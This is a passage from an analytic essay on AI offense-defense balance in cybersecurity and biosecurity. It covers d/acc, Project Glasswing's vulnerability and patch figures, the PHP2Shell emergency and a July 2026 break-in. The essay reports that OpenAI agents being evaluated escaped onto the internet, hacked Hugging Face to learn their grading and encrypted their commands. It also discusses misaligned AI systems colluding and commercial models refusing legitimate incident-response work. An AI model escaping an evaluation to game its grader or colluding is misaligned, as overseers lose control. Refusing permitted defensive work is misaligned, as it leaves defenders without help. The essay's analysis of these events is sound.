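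Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, so bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. This seems to overlook the skill needed to use that information. If a model can coach a beginner through a failed experiment, lack of skill becomes less of a barrier, and the screening of DNA orders has to stop people who would previously have failed on their own. Screening also works only if every supplier does it, and a person with a benchtop DNA printer may not need a supplier.

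Some harmful uses of AI break no rule, so no checkpoint stops them. Schneier (2026), in *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world*, warns that AI systems are learning to exploit loopholes in tax law, finance and democracy as well as in software, and that they can do damage without malicious intent by doing what people ask. Exploiting a tax loophole is usually legal, although Andreessen had said that he knew of no proposed misuse of AI that was legal. No filter can block it as an attack, and only a legislature can close the loophole, often after a long fight with the people who profit from it. If an AI found 500 such loopholes in a week, lawmakers would need decades to close them. Narayanan and Kapoor care a great deal about this general kind of harm, since they rank inequality and the erosion of democracy above catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. But their best examples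 of defenses come from computer security, where engineers can fix a flaw without changing the law.

They also leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is reasonable for one essay, but it means a government can't learn from the essay whether filters and updates would protect against a foreign army's AI.

### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

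In the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and the rest of the team. They expect recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and they think it would invalidate most of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI cannot do.

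The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace of diffusion. While hospitals were struggling with sepsis predictors, doctors started using ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that many of these people use AI only occasionally. But the AI Futures Project is most concerned with AI companies, governments and armies, and AI companies readily use their own latest models. Slow adoption by everyone else gives little protection if the danger comes from a few eager organizations.

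Alexander and the team think that Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards for controlling AI suit only the early stages, when AI is still about as capable as people. They borrow a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security problems into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password will probably stop an ordinary criminal, but nothing will stop Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. They write that ordinary computer security can assume the spam filter isn't plotting against its owner, but a spy agency can't assume this about its staff, so it works hard to find out whose side they are on. Alexander and the team would take the same approach to very capable AI, by making sure that it doesn't want to harm people in the first place.

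The comparison is useful because it shows that defense outside the model depends on the attacker having limited skill and patience. But it exaggerates, since intelligence services do fail, and good security makes their work slower and riskier even when it doesn't stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, however, relies on their doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. If they are wrong, their safeguards will have to work against an opponent they weren't designed for.

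Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed judging each danger by its offense-defense balance. In the same reply, Alexander and the team raise a general objection to relying on good AI, which is that if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned, "then there is no defense". In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on misaligned systems to protect them from each other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. Alexander and the team concede in a footnote that defense might be possible if only some of the systems were misaligned.

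This objection is very damaging to LeCun's version, in which AI provides the defense. It does less damage to Narayanan and Kapoor's, because many of the protections they favor involve no capable AI that could collude with an attacker. Examples include a rule that two employees must approve a large payment and a simple program that checks DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose having simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. The two sides mainly disagree about whether simple defenses would be good enough against a very capable opponent.

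Alexander and the team also doubt that spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. They ask whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find it easier in a world with a few large banks or in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They have a point about emergencies in which the authorities need to switch something off. But variety helps against an attack that exploits one widely used product, as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

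*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post from 2026, made many of the same objections with another year of evidence. It suggested that the original essay was still popular mainly because people wanted it to be true.

### What the two camps agree on

The two groups also wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. Both groups agreed that using AI more widely may help defenders respond to cyberattacks and other threats. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They therefore said that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give current systems autonomous control over anything critical.

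This rules out the simplest form of the argument that good AI will stop bad AI. LeCun expected AI systems to be subservient, and Andreessen thought they had no goals that could go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, among the best-known skeptics of catastrophic AI risk, signed a statement that defenders should not trust their own AI very far. That caution slows defense, as Byrnes had argued. Narayanan and Kapoor would reduce the delay by approving some kinds of action in advance, making changes reversible, and calling in a person only when something looks wrong.

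The statement also makes it easier to tell who is right. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone develops and deploys such a system within a decade, their view will have failed or will no longer be useful. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the prediction about persuasion clearly failed, staff training would protect much less against phishing. None of the executives named a comparably precise result that would change their minds.

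### What changed in 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated bug finding tends to favor defenders, and that restricting it would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". By September 2026, they thought it plausible that more capable agents would upset the balance in cybersecurity (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). They thought agents might soon make widespread attacks possible, and that this risk justified urgent action.

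They were responding to a summer in which AI agents had broken into real systems. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Many AI safety researchers saw this as a failure of alignment, while many security professionals blamed the neglect of basic precautions.

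Kapoor and Narayanan mostly side with the security professionals. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that extra money would probably do more good spent on control than on alignment. But they don't think 30-year-old security methods are enough, and they expect control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

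They also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Because they underestimated how unevenly AI improves, they say, the speed of its progress in areas such as hacking surprised them.

The first two admissions weaken an important part of the 2025 essay. The paperclip robot was supposed to be harmless because it would fail its early tests. In 2026, agents attacked outside companies during the tests, so testing, which was meant to catch dangerous behavior, caused some of the damage. Slow adoption could not help, because no customer had adopted anything yet. The third admission affects the time available to defenders. If hacking ability can jump ahead while other skills improve slowly, a hospital can't judge how long it has from the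 gradual pace of AI's effects on the rest of the economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think much of their framework has held up. They had expected dangerous behavior to become visible before it could do great harm, and they count the 2026 incidents as support. The agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, yet the public reacted fiercely. This is a fair reading of the known incidents, but an agent that hid its tracks well would be missing from the evidence.

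## Giving defenders the technology first: Vitalik Buterin's proposal and Project Glasswing

Vitalik Buterin and the AI company Anthropic both think defenders may lose unless somebody helps them get ahead. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Anthropic tried something narrower in April 2026, when it gave only selected defenders access to a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Both approaches depend on what defenders accomplish before attackers catch up, which people can partly measure.

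### Technologies that protect more than they threaten

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, about six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thinks AI is fundamentally different from earlier inventions and deserves special care, because a badly built superintelligence could cause a catastrophe or permanently take power away from humanity.

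Buterin calls his proposal d/acc. The "acc" means acceleration, and Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a follow-up essay in Chinese translation, Buterin (2025) restated the idea that people should favor technology that helps them defend themselves over technology that helps them do harm, and technology that spreads power over technology that hands it to an elite who decide what is right for everybody. He wants defense to work as it does in democratic Switzerland, not as it did under medieval lords whose castles protected the peasants.

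Buterin explained in an interview why he cares so much about defense. On the Mongolian steppe, he said, an army could ride anywhere, so people had to conquer or be conquered. People protected by mountains or water could safely trade and welcome foreigners. He hopes technology can make the rest of the world more like the mountains.

In biology, Buterin favors open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air. Air filters protect people even from pathogens that nobody has identified, and they are of little use to an attacker. In computer security, he favors ZK-SNARKs, a kind of cryptographic proof. A person can use one to prove to a website that they are over 18 without revealing their name or birth date, so the website holds no passport scans for a thief to steal. For disputes about facts, he likes prediction markets and Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a misleading post on X only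 if people who usually disagree find the correction helpful.

Most of these defenses don't need AI, and several resemble the downstream defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) credited Buterin with combining ideas that people usually treat as opposed, such as slowing down and going faster. A government could follow Buterin's advice by funding air filters generously while being careful with superintelligence.

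The advice is harder to follow when a technology helps attackers and defenders about equally. An AI model that finds software flaws is as useful to a thief as to a bank, so it fails Buterin's test unless somebody controls who gets it. But Buterin also distrusts that kind of control. Unchained quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

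### Why cheaper defense may not be enough

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the offense-defense balance objects that making defense cheaper does not by itself make it dominant, because defenders can improve a great deal and still lose.

Suppose, for example, that each person infected with a new virus would normally infect three others, and air filters prevent half of those infections. Each person then infects 1.5 others, so the epidemic still grows. To make it shrink, the filters and any other measures would have to prevent more than two thirds of infections. If an attacker designed a virus that each person would normally pass to ten others, these measures would have to prevent more than 90%.

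The filters would still be worth having, because they make other defenses more likely to arrive in time even when they can't stop the epidemic. If each round of infection takes five days, the virus that each infected person passes to three others goes from 100 new cases per round to a million in about six weeks. With filters it takes about sixteen weeks, which leaves ten more weeks to produce a vaccine or get people to stay at home.

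Other readers objected to Buterin's use of history. He points out that people have repeatedly used newer technology to fix problems that older technology caused, such as smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. Their objection is that people lived with those problems for years before fixing them, so the examples give little reassurance about an engineered virus or a rogue AI that could kill most people before anyone had developed a response.

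ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) summarizes two proposals from Vitalik Buterin's follow-up essay that go beyond building better defenses. He would make AI users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If liability proved too weak, he would support a worldwide "soft pause", using controls on industrial hardware to cut available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two and give people time to prepare.

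LeCun and Andreessen offered no fallback like Buterin's pause. By including one, Buterin concedes that good technology might not beat bad technology, which makes his version of the argument more credible. But the pause would conflict with his dislike of concentrated power, since somebody would have to be able to switch off most of the world's large computers. He would rather divide that power among several international bodies, though they would still be a small group.

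### Anthropic keeps a model back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model was general-purpose, but it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Project Glasswing was Anthropic's effort to use the model for defense first.

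According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations got access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using it and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations would join.

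Starting with these companies makes sense because billions of people use their software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix can protect users who have never heard of Anthropic. Glasswing therefore doesn't need most of the world's honest people to become defenders, whereas Howard's argument seemed to. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction, though he is an independent developer and had no access to the model under these terms.

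But Glasswing gives one company the kind of power that Buterin objects to, because Anthropic decides who counts as a defender. A hospital with unusual software, or a ministry that wrote its own, gets no direct help unless Anthropic or a partner chooses to provide it. Anthropic could reply that it meant the restriction to be temporary, and that publishing the model immediately would have made it available to criminals too.

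OpenAI and Google have related programs. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, gives security professionals who verify their identity fuller use of its models. Anthropic later started a similar program for its public models because safeguards against hackers can also block defenders. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its AI agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Mythos Preview has found far more flaws than that, but CodeMender's figure counts finished fixes.

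### 530 reports and 75 patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 update on early results, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

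While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6. The fixes made Firefox users safer, but the jump also suggests that the earlier search had missed most of the flaws. A still better model may find many more, and attackers will eventually have that model too.

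Open-source software was harder to fix. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects that much of the internet depends on, and counted the high- and critical-severity flaws at each step:

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
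| Patched | 75 |

Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, found that about 91% of the flaws they examined were real and about 62% were as serious as the model had estimated or close to it. If the 62% rate holds for the flaws they hadn't examined, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The 530 reports include 175 flaws that only the model had assessed, because some maintainers asked to receive reports before anyone had checked them.

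Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or about 14%. Anthropic gave two reasons why this figure makes the situation look worse than it was. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. But the company also acknowledged a shortage of people. Maintainers were already struggling with poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

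If the 75 patches took the six weeks since the launch, maintainers were fixing about 50 flaws a month. Fixing 3,900 within six months would require 650 a month, or 13 times as many. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, and it probably did, but volunteers cannot easily increase their work that much.

Companies that own their code can fix it faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the difference is largely because these companies could change the code themselves, without waiting for a volunteer.

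Anthropic wrote that software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, and is now limited by how quickly they can check, report and fix them. Its own spending did not fully match this view, since it offered 25 times as much in credits for the model as in donations to open-source groups. Defenders can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws, but a maintainer still has to read each patch and decide whether it is safe. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers deal with bug reports.

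Anthropic expects that in the long run, important code will be much harder to attack and hacking will be far less common. It worries more about the transition, when AI finds flaws quickly but people patch them slowly. This agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching by both sides helps attackers before it helps defenders.

### How long a head start lasts

A head start protects a system only if somebody finds its flaws, writes the patches and installs them before attackers get a similar model.

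The gap between closed and open-weight models is one estimate of how much time defenders have. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open model.

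If Mythos Preview followed this pattern, open models would match it six or seven months after April 7, between early October and early November 2026. With a gap of four months, they would have matched it by early August. Mythos Preview may have been a bigger advance than usual, in which case the head start lasted longer. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

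Some attackers don't have to wait for open models to catch up with closed ones. A hostile state may have its own models or steal someone else's, and a criminal may find a way around a closed model's safeguards. Once an open model catches up, its safeguards give little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation.

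Patching speed varies far more than these estimates of the gap. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, and about 8% were still open after a year. The table below adds Anthropic's average of two weeks for writing a patch, and assumes 30 days for finding, checking and reporting a flaw.

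| Days needed | Firm that installs patches within two weeks | Typical case | Slowest 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, check and report | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Write the patch | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Install it | 14 | 55 | more than 365 |
| Total | 58 | 99 | more than 409 |

The well-run firm and the typical case both finish within four months, so they have enough time even under AISI's shortest estimate. The slowest cases would need a head start of well over a year, so keeping Mythos Preview private for another two months would not have helped them.

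These numbers are optimistic because Anthropic's two-week average probably covers only flaws that already had patches, and most did not at the time. If a flaw waits 90 days for somebody to check and report it, the typical case takes 159 days. That is within six months but not within four, so for many organizations the outcome depends on how long flaws wait to be checked and reported.

Publishing a patch also shortens the defenders' head start, because attackers can learn from the patch, as GLM 5.3 did from Firefox's fixes. If users are slow to install it, defenders can lose a head start of several months on the day they publish it.

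Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models had made it pointless to debate whether Anthropic should withhold Mythos. That month the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren was right that nobody could keep such abilities private for long. But Mozilla was able to fix 271 flaws in a few months, and its users would have been worse off if attackers had received the model on the same day as Mozilla.

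### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to rush out fixes for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in.

According to David's *Check Your PHP Version* (2026), a developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but the fix stalled for months. The PHP Foundation attributed the delay to having too few specialists and making decisions by consensus, as EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) adds that researchers in 2024 thought nobody could exploit the bugs they found. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to show that attackers could.

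The researchers told the PHP Foundation privately, which gave defenders a head start of about two months. The Next Web reported that the audits behind the discovery used models from OpenAI and Google, so defenders could find flaws this important without Mythos Preview.

The head start ended early because information leaked. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from the following days, including one from Amazon, which runs decoy servers to observe attackers. Amazon first recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, but could not determine how the attacker had learned about them. The PHP project brought its release forward and published the patches on October 21. By then Amazon had also found several demonstration attacks, the earliest from about twelve hours before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass exploitation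 attempts began shortly after the release.

On a strict reading of the timing test, defenders failed, because no website could install an official patch before the attacks began. Many people expected a disaster. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Some Japanese banks went offline.

The disaster did not happen in the first weeks. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 22 that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, and that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described more than 50,000 attempts against one Dutch laboratory's monitoring systems, from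 over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, but only on decoy servers with settings that favored the attacker.

The security company Dream later reported finding traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that took full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the United States government. That is a tiny number for a flaw in software that runs most websites, but a foreign intelligence service may value access to one government server more than access to many online shops.

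Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. The emergency measures may have kept the number of break-ins low, so the low number doesn't show that they were unnecessary. Taking a website offline or patching it within hours gives attackers little opportunity. But defenders were also lucky, since the attack was much less reliable on ordinary busy servers than on test machines. The same delay with a flaw that was easier to exploit could have led to mass break-ins. SC Media UK also reported that the security company Trail of Bits had privately developed a version of the attack that worked on normal servers, so defenders might not be able to count on its unreliability for long.

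Large companies patched quickly. The web host DreamHost had updated its entire network by the day after the release, which protected every customer. But Blanco (2026), in *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte*, reported a count from October 28 of about 2.65 million servers whose self-reported version was still PHP 7.4. Versions 8.1 and older receive no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Some of those servers may have had unofficial patches from a hosting company, and some may not have been exploitable. But an owner who relied only on the PHP project for a fix would have stayed exposed however long the head start was.

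There were also few people to write the patches. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, published a week before the emergency, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money. A team member has to read every report and try to reproduce the problem. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, had written in September that AI tools were bringing in more reports, many of them useful but not about real vulnerabilities. The PHP Foundation used money from Alpha-Omega to hire a developer to help for a short period.

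Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reported that the PHP Foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security. They have a strong interest in doing so, but each would also benefit if only the others paid. The plan therefore has the same weakness as leaving a water company to protect its town. Two days after the October patches, somebody publicly disclosed another flaw that could let attackers run code on PHP servers. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on November 19, almost four weeks later, that PHP was still preparing the official fix.

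### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

AI can also help defenders avoid the race to find each flaw. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. Anthropic did the work with a partner company, Theorem.

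Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. A computer checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The method is old, but it used to take so much expert labor that few people could use it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In some of the 123 libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property it was trying to prove false.

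A proof can rule out flaws that testing misses. Even if a defender tries a billion inputs without crashing a program, an attacker may still find one that crashes it. A proof that no input can cause a certain kind of crash covers every input, including those nobody has thought of, so a better model can't help the attacker find an exception. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the defender has then found every flaw of that kind, and more searching won't help the attacker.

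Such proofs also fit Buterin's proposal better than Mythos Preview does. Attackers could exploit a list of unpatched flaws, so Anthropic had to restrict the model that produced it. A proof that a library lacks a certain flaw is of little use to an attacker, so developers can publish it immediately, and anyone with the right software can check it without joining a program or trusting Anthropic.

The proofs cover only part of what makes software secure. Some show that test programs built from a library for one type of chip cannot crash with a memory error. They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. A library could pass and still have a flaw unrelated to memory, such as letting anyone reset someone else's password. To rule that out, somebody would first have to state exactly who may reset a password, and a mistake in that statement would make the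 proof worthless.

Still, 123 libraries is a large number for a method that once took years to apply to a single system, and it is the best evidence so far for Anthropic's forecast that defenders will eventually win in software. Programmers will have to redo the proofs when they change the code, but that matters less if an AI can do most of the work. Somebody must also install the verified version, and the owner of a server that has run PHP 7.4 for years without an update is unlikely to do that soon.

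## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: AI on both sides

In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company had no warning, unlike the people fixing PHP, who had about two months of private warning. Hugging Face used AI to detect the break-in and work out what had happened, making this a rare documented case of AI defending against AI. However, leading commercial models refused to help the company.

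Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the defense. The company's servers constantly produce records, nearly all harmless, and language models search them for signs of trouble. The system flagged a break-in after several signs fitted together. Staff closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and digital keys. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents got in on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that staff may not have read the first warning right away.

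Hugging Face also had to work out what the agents had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events. At 30 seconds per event, a team of six analysts would need about three working days to review it. Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Speed matters because until a company knows which keys an intruder has copied, it must either replace all of them or risk leaving a stolen key active.

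Hugging Face published the results of a longer investigation on July 27 in a follow-up, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, puts the total at about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and the company used open models to decipher most of these. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

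OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the intruder was a group of its own models, which it had made less likely to refuse requests while testing their ability to hack.

### The models that refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with frontier models hosted by other companies. This required sending the models the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked those requests. Hugging Face, which did not name the providers, wrote that such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

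Narayanan and Kapoor had described the same weakness with their phishing example, in which a model can't tell a marketing email from a fraudulent one. Here the model mistakenly refused a legitimate request instead of helping with a harmful one. A security team trying to learn what a piece of code did to its servers sends the model the same code as a criminal checking whether it will work, so a filter that looks only at the request has to refuse both or help both.

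The company switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, where no provider's filter could block the work. This also meant that the stolen credentials referred to in the log did not have to leave the company's systems.

Defenders had been complaining about refusals for months. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had run into refusals with earlier GPT models. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Anthropic's Claude blocked a security professional's work and Anthropic approved wider access a few days after Helton registered for it.

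The government also helped decide what the companies' models would refuse. In June the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards on hacking. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restriction. Its organizer, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, complained in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before letting them release the models. The officials had a real problem to deal with, but the signatories had predicted roughly what happened to Hugging Face a month later.

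Most versions of the argument assume that defenders can use the AI they are said to have, and this case shows that the assumption can fail. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter compared the two sides by their models and computing power. By that measure Hugging Face was well placed, because it could buy access to excellent models. But any of those models that refused to read this log was less useful for the task than a weaker model that answered.

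GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the record of the attack, although it was weaker at hacking than the strongest closed models. LeCun expected the good AI to be the smarter one, but for this job it didn't have to be. Reading the record of an attack is probably easier than carrying one out, and much easier than finding the flaws beforehand, so a defender who wants to prevent break-ins may still need a model as strong as the attacker's.

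Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost to the refusals. It was also unusually well prepared for them, because it works with open models every day and owns the hardware to run them. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether smaller companies could manage with a much smaller model, or were "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four small desktop machines would run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of work. Even then, a company would have to buy the machines and learn to use them before an attack. Boudier (2026) urges security teams to do this in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide that Hugging Face hosted four days after the disclosure, but an organization like the water plant with one IT employee is unlikely to do so soon.

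### A case for open models?

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the case as support for publishing models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him as saying that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code, and that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." He argued that attackers already use agents and respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open source is the fastest way to get them to everyone. Forlini notes that Delangue's business is built around open models and that he had opposed restrictions on them before.

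Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, wrote that some frontier labs had claimed that open models are dangerous because they help attackers, and that safe closed models would protect everyone. That week a closed model launched an attack, other closed models refused to help the victim, and an open model helped instead. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, called this "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". Ng wrote that refusals have a place for requests such as directions for hurting someone. But Ng compared AI to a hammer, whose safety depends mostly on who is holding it, and accused a meaningful part of AI safety work of stoking fear to win rules that favor a few companies. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble.

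Ng is right about the refusals, and right that the closed models' filters did not protect Hugging Face. The filters failed because OpenAI had weakened them for a test and then lost control of the models. One of these models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Publishing its weights would not have made Hugging Face any safer, and would have let anyone with enough hardware launch the same kind of attack on purpose.

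Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure than its chief executive was. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its complaint on to the providers. It advised testing a capable model in advance and having it ready to run in-house. DeGrazia, who investigates break-ins and teaches a course on using local models for that work, agrees in *When Frontier Models Say No*, and lists lower costs and freedom from usage limits among their advantages. But DeGrazia also writes that investigators should not use only local models, because a commercial one is sometimes the better tool.

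Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and DeGrazia thinks they are probably already using such models. The model helped Hugging Face because it answered questions about malicious code, which would also make it useful to criminals. The Platformer newsletter argues that an open model as capable as Mythos might help hackers more than defenders, since no provider could suspend the hackers' accounts or report them to the police.

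An advocate could answer that the criminals will get such a model within months anyway, and that the filters will then stop only people who obey the rules. This is the best argument to draw from the case. It supports giving defenders models that don't refuse, but a closed provider can also do that for customers whose identity it has checked. It supports publishing the weights only if those checks prove too slow or too narrow, or if defenders can't safely send their data to another company.

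The dependence on a Chinese model worried people for different reasons. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) analyzed how an American company came to use a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one. Within days, the US government was discussing sanctions on Chinese models, on the grounds that their developers had trained them on American models' output. Sanctions would leave Hugging Face's copy in place, but they could make it illegal for an American company to use the model in the next emergency. In late July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, promised to share open tools for defense. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort, but if its members produce a strong American open model, American companies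 would no longer have to depend on a Chinese one.

### Whether the defenders won

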